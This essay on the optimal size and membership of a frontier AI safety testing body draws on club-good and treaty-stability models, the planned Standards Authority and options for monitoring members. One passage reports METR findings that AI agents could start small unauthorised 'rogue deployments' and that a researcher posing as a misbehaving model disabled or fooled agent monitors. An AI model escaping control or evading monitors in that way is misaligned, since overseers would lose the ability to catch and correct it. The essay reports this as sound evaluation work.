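The usual example is a swimming pool. More members reduce what each one pays, but they also crowd the pool. The best number of members and the best size of pool therefore depend on each other. Essential Scholars (2023) explains in its introduction to Buchanan that he solved for both together, because a club that admits more people may also want to build a bigger pool.

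A simple cost model shows how this might work for a testing body. The numbers are illustrative. Let *F* be the fixed cost of building and maintaining the tests, which *n* members share equally. Let *c* be what it costs each member to deal with each of the others: negotiating access, agreeing on methods, protecting secrets. The yearly cost per member is then

F/n + c(n − 1).

An extra member reduces everyone's share of the fixed cost, *F*, but gives everyone one more partner to coordinate with, at a cost of *c* each. The cost per member is lowest where the two effects balance, at *n* = √(*F*/*c*). If *F* is $36m and *c* is $1m, that is six members. A sixth member saves each of the others $1.2m on the tests and adds $1m in coordination, while a seventh saves them only $0.86m for the same added $1m.

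| Members | Share of fixed cost | Coordination with other members | Total per member | Total with a central office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $12m | $2m | $14m | $13m |
| 6 | $6m | $5m | $11m | $7m |
| 12 | $3m | $11m | $14m | $4m |
| 40 | $0.9m | $39m | $39.9m | $1.9m |

Any size from four to nine costs each member $12m or less, so a body in that range could choose its members on other grounds. Getting the two costs roughly right matters more than finding the exact best size. The cheapest size would be three if coordination cost $4m per partner instead of $1m, and 12 if it cost $0.25m.

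The best size also depends on how ambitious the tests are, as in Buchanan's pool example. Suppose a much broader suite costs $144m a year. The cost per member is then lowest with 12 members, who would pay $23m each. Twelve members with the broad suite are better off than six with the narrow one only if the extra tests are worth at least $12m a year to each of them.

The last column of the table shows what happens if members deal with a central office instead of with one another, at a flat charge of $1m each. The cost per member becomes F/n + $1m, which keeps falling as the body grows, so coordination no longer sets an upper limit on its size. The central office saves each member $1m in a body of three and $10m in a body of 12.

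This depends on the office being able to do its work for $1m per member at any size. That may be realistic for standard contracts and scheduled tests, but it is less so if the office has to reconcile the members' views on every question, because the number of possible disagreements grows with the number of pairs, from 15 among six members to 780 among 40. A central office also does not remove other limits on size. For example, a larger body is still more likely to leak secret questions if its members hold copies of them.

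The model also treats *F* as fixed, although a body with more developers has more AI models to test. If each developer adds $2m of testing and pays for it, its cost rises by $2m whatever the size of the body, so the cheapest size stays the same.

A larger objection is that the model gives the size that is cheapest for members, who may want a smaller body than the public does. Olson pointed out that firms want few competitors when they are trying to keep prices up, but welcome allies when they are lobbying for a tax cut. Members of a testing body could have both attitudes, because a new member helps pay for the tests but, if customers treat membership as a mark of quality, also makes that mark less valuable to the others.

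### Why a treaty may attract few signatories

A body can be the cheapest size and still lose its members if each would do better by leaving while the rest carry on. Economists have studied this problem for pollution treaties, because no world government can force a country to join one or stay in it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) analyses it with two models. In the first, the number of signatories, the terms of the treaty and the behaviour of outsiders all depend on one another. In the second, countries deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a cheat, but only with punishments they wouldn't later prefer to call off.

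In both models, Barrett found that when many countries share the resource, a treaty could do little to improve on what they would do without one. According to *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, the basic version of this kind of model allows no more than three signatories, provided that every country's emissions stay above zero.

An invented example, much simpler than Barrett's models, shows the reasoning. Ten equal developers can each contribute $10m to safety testing that benefits all ten, whether or not they contribute. Members of the agreement decide together whether to contribute, and they go ahead only if they gain from it themselves.

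Suppose first that every contribution is worth $4m to each developer. Two members would each pay $10m for $8m of benefit, so they wouldn't go ahead. Three members would each receive $12m and gain $2m. None of the three would leave, because the other two would then stop and the leaver would lose its $2m. But a fourth member has a reason to leave, because it gains $6m inside the agreement and would gain $12m outside it, where it would pay nothing and the other three would still contribute. The agreement therefore settles at three members.

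If a contribution were worth only $1.1m to each developer, nine members would lose money, but ten would come out $1m ahead. Each member knows the agreement would collapse if it left, so all ten would stay.

| Value of each contribution to each developer | Stable number of members | Total gain with that number | Total gain if all ten contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4m | 3 | $90m | $300m |
| $1.1m | 10 | $10m | $10m |

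The agreement has few members exactly when full cooperation would be worth most. If testing is very valuable, a small group will pay for it and everyone else can rely on that group. Everyone stays in the agreement when testing is barely worth its cost, because nobody can rely on the others to continue, but full cooperation then gains them little.

Barrett's later paper, *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), formally proves Olson's idea that only a small number of countries can sustain full cooperation by themselves. But what counts as small depends on the problem, and can mean fewer than three countries or as many as 200. The paper therefore doesn't support a rule that a testing body should stop at three members.

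### Trade penalties and entry conditions

The limit depends on the assumption that outsiders keep the benefit and lose nothing by staying out, so a penalty on outsiders can raise it. In the example with contributions worth $4m, suppose all ten developers have joined. Each gains $30m, but one that left would gain $36m. If leaving also cost a developer more than $6m in lost trade or lost access to shared information, all ten would stay. The members still have to be willing to impose the penalty, which may be expensive for them if the leaver is a major supplier or customer.

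An entry condition works by making each member's decision count. If the agreement takes effect only when all ten developers join, a developer that refuses can't free-ride on the others and loses the $30m it would have gained from a working agreement. But the other nine would gain $26m each by going ahead without it, so they would be tempted to drop the condition, and the developer that refuses may expect them to. Requiring everyone to join also lets any one developer hold out for better terms.

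The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used both devices. It limits trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and it could not take effect until at least 11 parties, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Almost every country eventually joined, which the basic models can't explain. It's hard to know how much the two rules contributed, because substitutes for the chemicals also made it easier to comply.

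Trade can affect membership even without a penalty. In *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, countries produce and consume fossil fuel and other goods and trade them on world markets. The number of signatories can then be much larger than three, if the signatories set their policy first and the other countries respond. However, more signatories help only if total emissions also fall further. The length of its membership list would likewise be a poor measure of a testing body's success, since companies will readily join an agreement that requires little of them.

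Another response is to leave out most of the potential members. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends climate negotiations among the twenty or so largest emitters instead of every member of the United Nations. If the talks broke down into two or three competing treaties, emissions would still fall. The recommendation depends on the largest emitters taking part, and the article finds no benefit in splitting the UN's members into smaller groups.

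### When a few developers are much larger than the rest

The assumption that members are equal fits frontier AI worst. Suppose that a $30m test suite is worth $100m in total to ten developers, and that the largest three receive 40%, 25% and 15% of the benefit while the other seven share the remaining 20%. The largest would gain $40m, so it would pay for the whole suite alone if it had to. The second and third would also gain $40m combined, so they could fund it together. Olson's argument about unequal groups and Oliver and Marwell's argument about a few large contributors both imply that such a body can start with very few members, even if many others benefit.

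Who will pay is less clear. If all ten share the cost in proportion to their benefit, the largest developer pays $12m. If it leaves, the other nine still gain from the suite, but each of their bills rises by two-thirds. The largest developer can therefore bargain for a lower fee or more influence by threatening to leave. But the others know that it would rather pay for the suite alone than have no suite, so they have a reason to hold out too. The theory doesn't determine the outcome, and agreeing on a written cost-sharing rule before the body starts work is probably safer than letting threats decide who pays what.

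A small developer's departure has much less effect on the body. If one of the seven receives 3% of the benefit, its proportional fee is only $0.9m. Barrett's problem is therefore most serious for small developers, because the tests will continue without them and each can gain by leaving. But they are also the cheapest to keep. Access to threat reports worth more than $0.9m a year would be enough to keep this developer, as long as the body stops sending the reports to companies that leave.

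The untested models matter more than the money. A small developer that contributes 3% of the budget may still release a dangerous model, and three members could secure the budget without providing enough frontier coverage. The body can secure its funding from the few largest developers and then charge later entrants low fees, whatever order it admits them in.

The assumption that outsiders receive the full benefit is only partly right. Outsiders gain if a member's tests prevent an accident that would have damaged public confidence in every AI company, but they don't gain from reports that the body sends only to members or certificates that it gives only to models it has tested. The more benefits a body can reserve for members, the less Barrett's limit applies, and the more the body's best size depends on how hard it is to coordinate members.

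Barrett assumes that nobody can enforce the agreement. This assumption fits a voluntary body, and it fits an international body better than a national one. It would no longer hold in the United States if a model had to pass the body's tests before release there, as Hassabis proposed. A developer that wanted to sell in the US then couldn't avoid the tests by leaving the body, however many members it had.

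## Choosing which developers, evaluators and governments to admit

A body with six members could test almost every frontier model or hardly any, depending on who the members are. Whoever chooses them should therefore first consider how many frontier models the body could test.

### What a missing developer costs

Suppose four developers each release five frontier models a year, and three of the developers form a testing body. The body covers 15 of the 20 models, or 75%. A body made up of two of the four developers and ten smaller companies without frontier models has four times as many members but covers only 50% of the models.

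Even 75% is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose an untested model has a 4% chance of reaching the public with a serious flaw, and testing reduces this to 1%. The table shows how many seriously flawed models to expect each year with these invented numbers.

| Arrangement | From the three founders | From the fourth developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tests | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| The three founders test | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
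| The three founders test twice as well | 0.075 | 0.20 | 0.275 |
| All four test | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Once the founders test their models, the fourth developer releases a quarter of all models but accounts for 57% of the flawed ones. Admitting it prevents 0.15 flawed releases a year, twice as many as the founders would prevent by improving their tests enough to halve the remaining risk in their own models. This assumes that a flaw does the same damage whichever developer's model it is in. If the fourth developer's models are weaker and their flaws do half the damage, admitting it and improving the tests are equally useful.

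A developer outside the body can also weaken the testing inside it. If members wait 30 days for results before each release and the outsider doesn't, the outsider can reach customers a month earlier, and the members will start asking for shorter tests.

The members may have good reasons to distrust the fourth developer, and they may share fewer threat reports if it can read them. But coverage only requires a developer to submit its models, so the body could offer a limited membership that includes testing but not access to anyone else's reports.

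### How far behind the outsiders are

It is realistic to assume that a fourth developer is nearly as capable as the leaders. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Kahn (2026) wrote in *A FINRA for AI?* that it almost equalled the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic, much sooner than many people had expected.

A journalist made that judgment in the days after the release, and the gap may have widened since. In August, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), pointed to near-weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Some observers guessed that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. If they were right, the leaders' progress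 helps their followers keep up, and a body of only leaders can't rely on a long head start.

What such a body can achieve depends on how far outside developers trail its members. Suppose its testers find in January that the leading models can help attack power grids, and the members put safeguards around that ability. If an outsider trails by six months, its untested model has the same ability in July. The body has usefully given grid operators six months to repair their systems, but it hasn't kept the ability from people who would misuse it. If the outsider trails by only one month, the body has achieved very little.

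The body can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation, but only after release. By then nobody can recall the weights, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out. Governments and companies can learn from such tests what to defend against, but the tests shouldn't count towards coverage.

No admission policy will cover every model. Kahn notes that even if a model had to pass the body's tests before sale in the United States, a government could still build a powerful model for its own military and never sell it there.

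### Three conjectures about membership

*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), by the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal, assumes that states deliberately design institutions to solve particular problems. It offers 16 conjectures about which designs suit which problems, including three about whom to admit. Each of the three holds only if other things are equal. Because they concern institutions among states, they can guide a body of companies but not prove anything about it.

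One argument is that membership should be more restrictive when enforcement is harder, that is, when members have more to gain by breaking the rules. An institution that admits everyone also admits free riders, whereas the threat of exclusion gives them a reason to comply. This argument applies well to keeping test questions secret, since a developer could gain a lot by training on them. It applies less well to safety testing itself, because excluding a developer that is likely to cheat protects the members' secrets but leaves that developer's models untested.

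Koremenos and colleagues also expected restrictive membership where the parties are unsure of one another's preferences. If members must give something up to join, only those who care about the institution's aims will do so, and the entry requirement reveals who they are. Suppose membership is worth $20m to a developer that wants good tests and $8m to one that only wants the reputation. A $10m entry fee keeps out the second developer, but it also keeps out a sincere startup to which membership is worth $5m. A fee therefore partly selects for size. It is better to require something that burdens an insincere company more than a sincere one, such as letting outside testers examine a model and publish what they find.

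The remaining conjecture is that membership should be more inclusive when the parties disagree about how to divide the gains, because more members create more opportunities for trade-offs. For example, a developer of open-weight models may refuse a testing rule that suits developers who keep their models private. Governments can offer this developer lower testing costs, which the other developers can't. If five governments each require a separate $2m test for each model, a developer that releases five models a year pays $50m. If all five accept the same test, it pays $10m, and it may accept a rule it dislikes in return for the saving.

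The conjectures conflict less when they are applied to the body's separate tasks than when they are applied to the body as a whole. Few organisations should have access to shared secrets, because sharing them raises problems of enforcement and trust. Writing standards raises a dispute over who benefits and who bears the burden, so more of those affected should take part.

### The Frontier Model Forum's entry rules

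The Frontier Model Forum has a restrictive membership policy. A 2024 version of its membership page lists three criteria. A company must prove that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety that includes publicly acknowledging the risks of those models, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work.

The capability requirement excludes evaluators, universities and governments, along with companies that don't yet have the resources to meet it. The public acknowledgment is a weak test of sincerity, because an insincere company can publish one just as easily. The safety record could be a better test, depending on how strictly existing members judge it.

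The Frontier Model Forum is less restrictive about what counts as a frontier model. In 2024 its *Our mission* defined one as a model that does better in capability assessments than every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore trail the leaders by several months and still meet this definition. If Kahn was right about Kimi K3, Moonshot would easily have met it in July 2026, though the company would also have needed to satisfy the other criteria.

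The members also govern the Forum. It is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for business leagues, and it does not lobby. According to the September 2026 version of the Frontier Model Forum's page, its executive director, Chris Meserole, answers to a board of representatives from the member companies, whose fees fund the organisation. The 2024 version also mentioned plans for a global advisory board of leaders from across the field, but the later version's account of governance omits it. This structure makes sense for a club that exchanges threat reports under an agreement among its members, but it would be a poor one for a body that decides whether a model is safe to release, because the companies that submit the models would choose the people who run the tests.

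### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

Hassabis ran Google DeepMind when he published his proposal in July 2026. He stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He modelled the proposal on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices US brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

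Hassabis wanted most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need to hire leading experts and pay for large amounts of computing. To balance this, he proposed a board made up mostly of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that industry, government and open-source developers would also have seats. The body would test for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities and use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier.

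Axios reports a review period of up to 30 days before release, while Kahn reports at least 30 days. A maximum would matter a great deal to developers, but testers would have more use for a minimum. SiliconANGLE quotes Hassabis as writing that the change from voluntary review to a condition of entry to the US market "could quickly follow" once the assessment proved "effective and robust". *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks.

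The rules would apply to frontier models from any country. A Chinese developer would have to pass an American test to sell in the US, but the published accounts describe no board seat for foreign developers or governments. That may be enough to cover models sold in the US, but it gives foreign developers little reason to submit models they don't plan to sell there.

The heads of the other two leading developers wanted different memberships. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, which would regulate developers instead of admitting them as members. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the agency with the US aviation regulator and the forum with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

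Altman nonetheless called Hassabis's proposal "thoughtful", and the heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies endorsed it. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, objected that it needed independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a clear path from voluntary to mandatory testing. His objection also matters for admission, because a voluntary body covers only the developers that choose to join.

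### From Hassabis's plan to the Standards Authority

The Trump administration considered creating such a body itself. It drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new AI regulation, according to 李's account of The Information's reporting. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

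Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing an AI safety standards body before Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later and traced the idea to Hassabis, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. On 24 September, The Information reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight, which Hassabis's model had included.

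The result would be the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Besides certifying auditors and setting rules for incident reports, it would support outside testing before release and spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. Much else was undecided in late September:

- The working group had not settled whether the Authority would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some of the group doubted that the Center had enough resources.
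- It had not settled the membership rules. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.
- It had considered several people for the top jobs, including former advisers to Presidents Trump and Biden, but had not approached all of them.
- Nobody had set out what powers of enforcement the Authority would have, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

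Most of these details come from unnamed people who spoke to one outlet, and OpenAI has publicly confirmed only the talks. As far as public reporting shows, none of the three companies had announced a launch by 4 December 2026, so the Authority should still count as a plan.

The table compares the developers in this plan with those in two existing arrangements.

| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | Planned Standards Authority |
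|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Founders |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Probably outside the first assessments |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | Undecided |
| Nvidia, SpaceX | No | Yes | Undecided |
| Moonshot | No | No | Undecided |

The planned Authority resembles the three-member body in the worked example, and it could be missing more than one capable developer. Meta would be the easiest of these to add, at least on paper, since it already belongs to the Forum and has agreed under the White House accord to hire an external auditor.

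### The case for starting with three

Three companies can agree on rules faster than thirty. If each founder has a 90% chance of accepting a draft and all must accept it, the draft passes 73% of the time with three founders, 35% with ten and about 1% with forty. Bargaining would improve those odds, but it takes time. The three companies also have recent practice at working together. By mid-September they had been cooperating on safety for several weeks, according to OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane.

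Members of a small group can also trust one another with more, including unreleased models and embarrassing failures, because fewer people might leak them. If the first tests turn out badly, the founders can change them without renegotiating an agreement among dozens of organisations.

But the founders would also be writing rules for companies they compete with, and a complicated or expensive certification process would protect the founders even if nobody intended it to. The three already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through such a process, as Axios notes, and startups and open-source developers mostly don't. Suppose certification costs $5m per model. A company with $20bn in revenue and five models would pay about 0.1% of its revenue, while a startup with $50m in revenue and one model would pay 10%.

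Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules but objected to who was writing them. Cohere competes with those labs, so both sides have a commercial interest. According to BetaKit, Cohere has signed the Paris call, under which companies agreed to permit some independent testing. That makes his complaint harder to dismiss as an excuse for avoiding tests.

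Zuckerberg's objection goes further. He rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Companies that test separately may catch problems that a shared standard would miss, and his approach makes it clear whom to blame. But a company that releases a dangerous model bears only part of the damage, so it has too little reason to test thoroughly. And if each company chooses its own tests, customers and governments can't compare the results.

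Open-weight developers have a more specific worry about Hassabis's proposal that labs work with the body on serious flaws found after release. A company that runs its model on its own computers can quickly fix it for every user, but an open-weight developer can't fix copies that others have already downloaded. A rule requiring such fixes would amount to a ban on open-weight frontier models. Exempting open-weight models would be just as hard to justify, since users can remove their safeguards. A fair standard would probably test all models for the same dangerous abilities, but test open-weight models without their safeguards. Open-weight developers could still fail that test more often, so they should at least help write it.

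The three founders could start alone if they set a deadline for admitting others. Their first rules could expire after a year unless a wider membership renews them, and they could publish the criteria for joining on the first day. Without a deadline, the founders have little reason to admit anyone else once the rules suit them.

### Competition law

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a shared testing body is such an agreement. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver" to cover certain conversations about safety. Lehane saw no need for one. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that several experts agreed with Lehane, saying that existing legal doctrines allow companies to coordinate on preventing a catastrophe. They pointed to an earlier statement by the US antitrust authorities that companies may share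 information about cybersecurity.

Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together, since the regulation could keep new competitors out. Only a month earlier, he had described competition among model developers as "pretty ferocious" and had been more worried about monopolies in chips, energy and construction. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, summarizing Hanley and Rao's blunter article in the *Washington Monthly* (2026), calls the request "a ruse".

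The disagreement is partly about what the companies would agree to do. They can share a test for biological risk and still compete. An agreement to slow development, which Hassabis's body might coordinate, is much harder to defend because it limits what the companies offer their customers. A body may therefore not need a waiver unless it coordinates slowdowns as well as testing.

If customers or the law require the body's certificate, excluding a rival developer could keep it out of the market, which creates an antitrust risk. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, had filled a private standards association's annual meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. The US Supreme Court held that they were not immune from antitrust liability. The standard was about fire safety, so a safety purpose doesn't protect members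 who use the body against a competitor. A testing body can reduce this risk by admitting developers on published, technical criteria, giving reasons for any refusal, and having someone other than a competitor hear appeals.

### Evaluators, governments and civil society

The body needs developers in order to cover frontier models, but if it admitted only developers, it would be judging its own members' products. Evaluators add skill and some distance from the developers. They also have their own interests, especially if the body certifies auditors, because an evaluator that helps write the certification rules can make them fit its own methods and exclude its competitors. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs the evaluator METR, is a candidate for scientific adviser to the Standards Authority. She has obvious expertise, but METR might later want the Authority's certificate, so she would have to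 stay out of that decision.

Governments can offer classified knowledge about weapons, legal powers, and access to their markets. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would legislate to make frontier AI companies allow independent evaluation, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of countries willing to regulate. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr recommend that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil share testing facilities and let companies into their combined markets only after testing. Their plan could extend testing to developers that would never join a club of American companies.

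A government may also use what it learns for other purposes. In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after a report that someone had bypassed a safeguard. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. After that, a developer may hesitate to tell a government about a bypass. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September, one day after the White House accord, the FTC began investigating AI labs over possible harm to consumers. Investigating is the FTC's job, but a developer will be more candid if the testing body states in advance which officials can see its reports and what they may do with them.

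Civil society groups can speak for people who would suffer from a dangerous model but have no part in building or testing it. Accounts of Hassabis's board mention experts, industry, government and open-source developers, but not consumer groups, trade unions or human rights organisations. These groups often lack the technical staff to judge a test, and some depend on donors who have strong views about AI or a financial stake in it. But the groups can still judge whether the body is testing for the right harms without seeing secret test questions. Whether to admit each kind of member is a separate decision from how many votes to give it.

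### An admission checklist

Before refusing a developer, the body should work out which frontier models would go untested and whether it could test them without making the developer a full member. It can then ask the following of each applicant.

| Applicant | Reasons to admit it | Conflict of interest | Condition of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | It releases frontier models, or soon will, and will submit them before release | It gains from easy tests of its own models and hard tests of its rivals' | It takes no part in judging its own or its rivals' models |
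| Evaluator | It has tested for a risk that the body covers, and has staff to spare | It depends on developers for access and often for income, and gains if few competitors win certification | It discloses its clients and funders, meets the body's independence rules, and stays out of decisions on certification |
| Government | It can supply expert testers or classified knowledge, or will accept the body's results in place of its own tests | It may favour its own companies, want dangerous abilities for its own use, or punish a developer for a candid report | It agrees in writing on who may see reports and how they may use them |
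| Civil society group | It represents people whom the models could harm, or knows about a harm that the others overlook | It may depend on a donor with a stake in the result, or gain attention from an alarming finding | It discloses its funding and keeps dangerous technical details confidential |

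## Paying for monitoring as membership grows

Conditions of entry are little use unless somebody checks that members keep to them. A developer could, for example, leave its riskiest model out of the tests or train on questions it promised to delete. Each new member means more checking, but how much more depends mostly on who does it.

### Four ways to check a member

The cheapest method is self-reporting, in which developers test their own models and send the body the results. Developers can find almost anything they look for, but they may not look very hard, and they choose what to report. An outside reviewer can help by spotting a weak argument or a missing test. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or parts of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. But a reviewer will struggle to find a problem that the company left out.

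In peer testing, members test one another's models directly. Rivals know where such models tend to fail and have a motive to find faults. But they also have a motive to be lenient, since their own models will be tested in turn. And a developer may not want to give a competitor the access that a thorough test requires.

A central evaluator is one organisation that tests models on behalf of all members. It can notice when several members' models share a flaw, and developers may trust it with secrets they would never show a rival. METR came close to this role in the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The exercise ran from 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

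METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. To reach these conclusions, METR needed to know how the companies used the models internally, which it could not have learned by testing the public versions.

An embedded evaluator, an outside tester with standing access inside a developer, can show whether staff follow the company's safety procedures and whether its safeguards work. In one trial, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have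 caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore thinks current models, which do their hard thinking in readable text, would find it very hard to do the same.

| Method | What it can detect | Access it needs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Whatever the developer looks for and is willing to report | None beyond what the developer already has | The developer |
| Peer testing | Flaws that the developer's own tests missed | Rivals' models, preferably before release and with some safeguards off | Each member pays its own testers |
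| Central evaluator | Flaws in any member's models, and patterns across members | Every member's models, plus internal information for a deeper assessment | Members through their dues, or donors or governments |
| Embedded evaluators | Ignored procedures, weak internal monitoring, risky models in internal use | Systems, documents and staff inside the developer | Preferably a common fund, otherwise donors or the developer |

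### How the work grows with each member

Suppose each member releases four models a year and every member tests every other member's models. With *n* members there are 4*n* models, and each model has *n* − 1 testers, so the body needs 4*n*(*n* − 1) tests a year. A central evaluator that tests each model once needs only 4*n*.

The staff numbers are based on a test taking 10 person-weeks and a tester working 48 weeks a year. The table also shows the staff needed for two central evaluators that both test every model, and for two embedded evaluators working full-time at each developer. All the numbers are illustrative.

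| Members | Every member tests every other | One central evaluator | Two central evaluators | Embedded pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 tests, 5 staff | 12 tests, 2.5 staff | 24 tests, 5 staff | 6 staff |
| 6 | 120 tests, 25 staff | 24 tests, 5 staff | 48 tests, 10 staff | 12 staff |
| 12 | 528 tests, 110 staff | 48 tests, 10 staff | 96 tests, 20 staff | 24 staff |

When membership grows from three to 12, peer testing needs 22 times as many staff and a central evaluator needs four times as many. If a test takes five person-weeks instead of ten, both need half as many staff, so the ratio between them stays the same.

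Peer testing is also hard on small members. In a body of 12, each member has to test 44 rival models a year, which takes about nine full-time staff. A startup would have to do the same amount of testing even if it had only a single release of its own.

But peer testing only requires this many tests if every member tests every other member. If the body assigns two rivals to each model at random, it needs 8*n* tests, or 96 for 12 members, the same as with two central evaluators. Random assignment also makes it harder for two developers to agree to test each other leniently.

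Self-reports take even less staff time to monitor. If reading a report takes one person-week, one person can handle all 48 reports from a body of 12. The body could then have an outside tester repeat a quarter of the tests, chosen at random, which would take another 2.5 staff. A developer that leaves a flaw out of one report would have at most a one-in-four chance of getting caught, and whether that deters it depends on the penalty.

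### What it costs to depend on one evaluator

A central evaluator looks cheap partly because the staff numbers leave out the consequences of its mistakes. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the fourth developer, that 4% of models have a serious flaw and a test catches three-quarters of those models. The members of a 12-member body would then produce about 1.9 flawed models a year, and a single evaluator would miss 0.48 of them, or roughly one every two years.

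A second evaluator that catches three-quarters of what the first one missed would reduce the number of flawed releases to 0.12 a year. The body would pay for ten more staff and prevent one flawed release about every three years, which is probably worth it if the flaw could cause a disaster. Having all 11 rivals test every model would prevent nearly all the remaining flawed releases, but it would take 90 more staff than using two evaluators and prevent only about one more flawed release every eight years.

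This assumes that the two evaluators' mistakes are unrelated. If they use the same tests, the second may catch only half of what the first missed, and the body would still release 0.24 flawed models a year. A second evaluator is therefore more useful if it has its own methods, even if they are slightly worse.

A single evaluator can also stop working. If it loses its funding or staff for three months, 12 of the 48 models will either wait for testing or be released untested. Its access to every member's models also makes it an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case, but a serious breach at a central evaluator would affect every member.

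### Forest guards in Kumaon

Two field studies of forests suggest how group size affects people's willingness to pay for monitoring. In Kumaon, in the Indian Himalaya, village councils manage local forests and can hire guards to keep out people who cut wood illegally. *Group Size and Collective Action* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2001) combined a mathematical model with data from these councils and found that middle-sized groups were better than small or large ones at paying for guards.

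Their explanation for the small groups was that a village can't hire less than one guard. If a guard costs $1,200 a year and no household will pay more than $30, a village needs at least 40 households to hire one. They argued that in large groups the cost of monitoring rises faster than membership, because there are more people to watch and more dues to collect.

A central evaluator also has a minimum size, because it needs specialists in several risks and people to handle security and contracts. Suppose the smallest credible evaluator has ten staff and costs $3m a year. Three members would pay $1m each, although their tests would take up only a quarter of the staff's time. Twelve members would keep all ten staff busy and pay $250,000 each. Beyond twelve members, the evaluator would have to hire in proportion to its membership, so further growth wouldn't reduce what each member pays. A very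 small body is therefore expensive for every member, as in the earlier model of members' costs.

The Kumaon result is only suggestive. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013) object in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes* that the result came from plotting monitoring against group size without controlling for other factors. For instance, the middle-sized villages might also have been richer.

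### Household patrols in Wolong

Yang and colleagues did control for such differences in their own study of the Wolong Nature Reserve in Sichuan, China. Since 2001 the reserve has paid local households to watch parcels of forest for illegal logging. It assigned groups of one to 16 households to the parcels, and households could not choose their parcel or their partners. If they had chosen their partners, friends might have formed small groups, which would have made small groups look better than they are.

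Each group decides how to patrol. If the reserve's staff find illegal logging on a parcel, they cut the payment to every household in the group, unless the group has reported the loggers.

The researchers surveyed 156 households about the time they spent on monitoring, and used satellite maps to measure how forest cover changed on 151 parcels between 2001 and 2007. Effort per household was highest in groups of eight or nine, at 9.2 days of labour a year. Forest cover grew most in groups of nine, by 15.8%.

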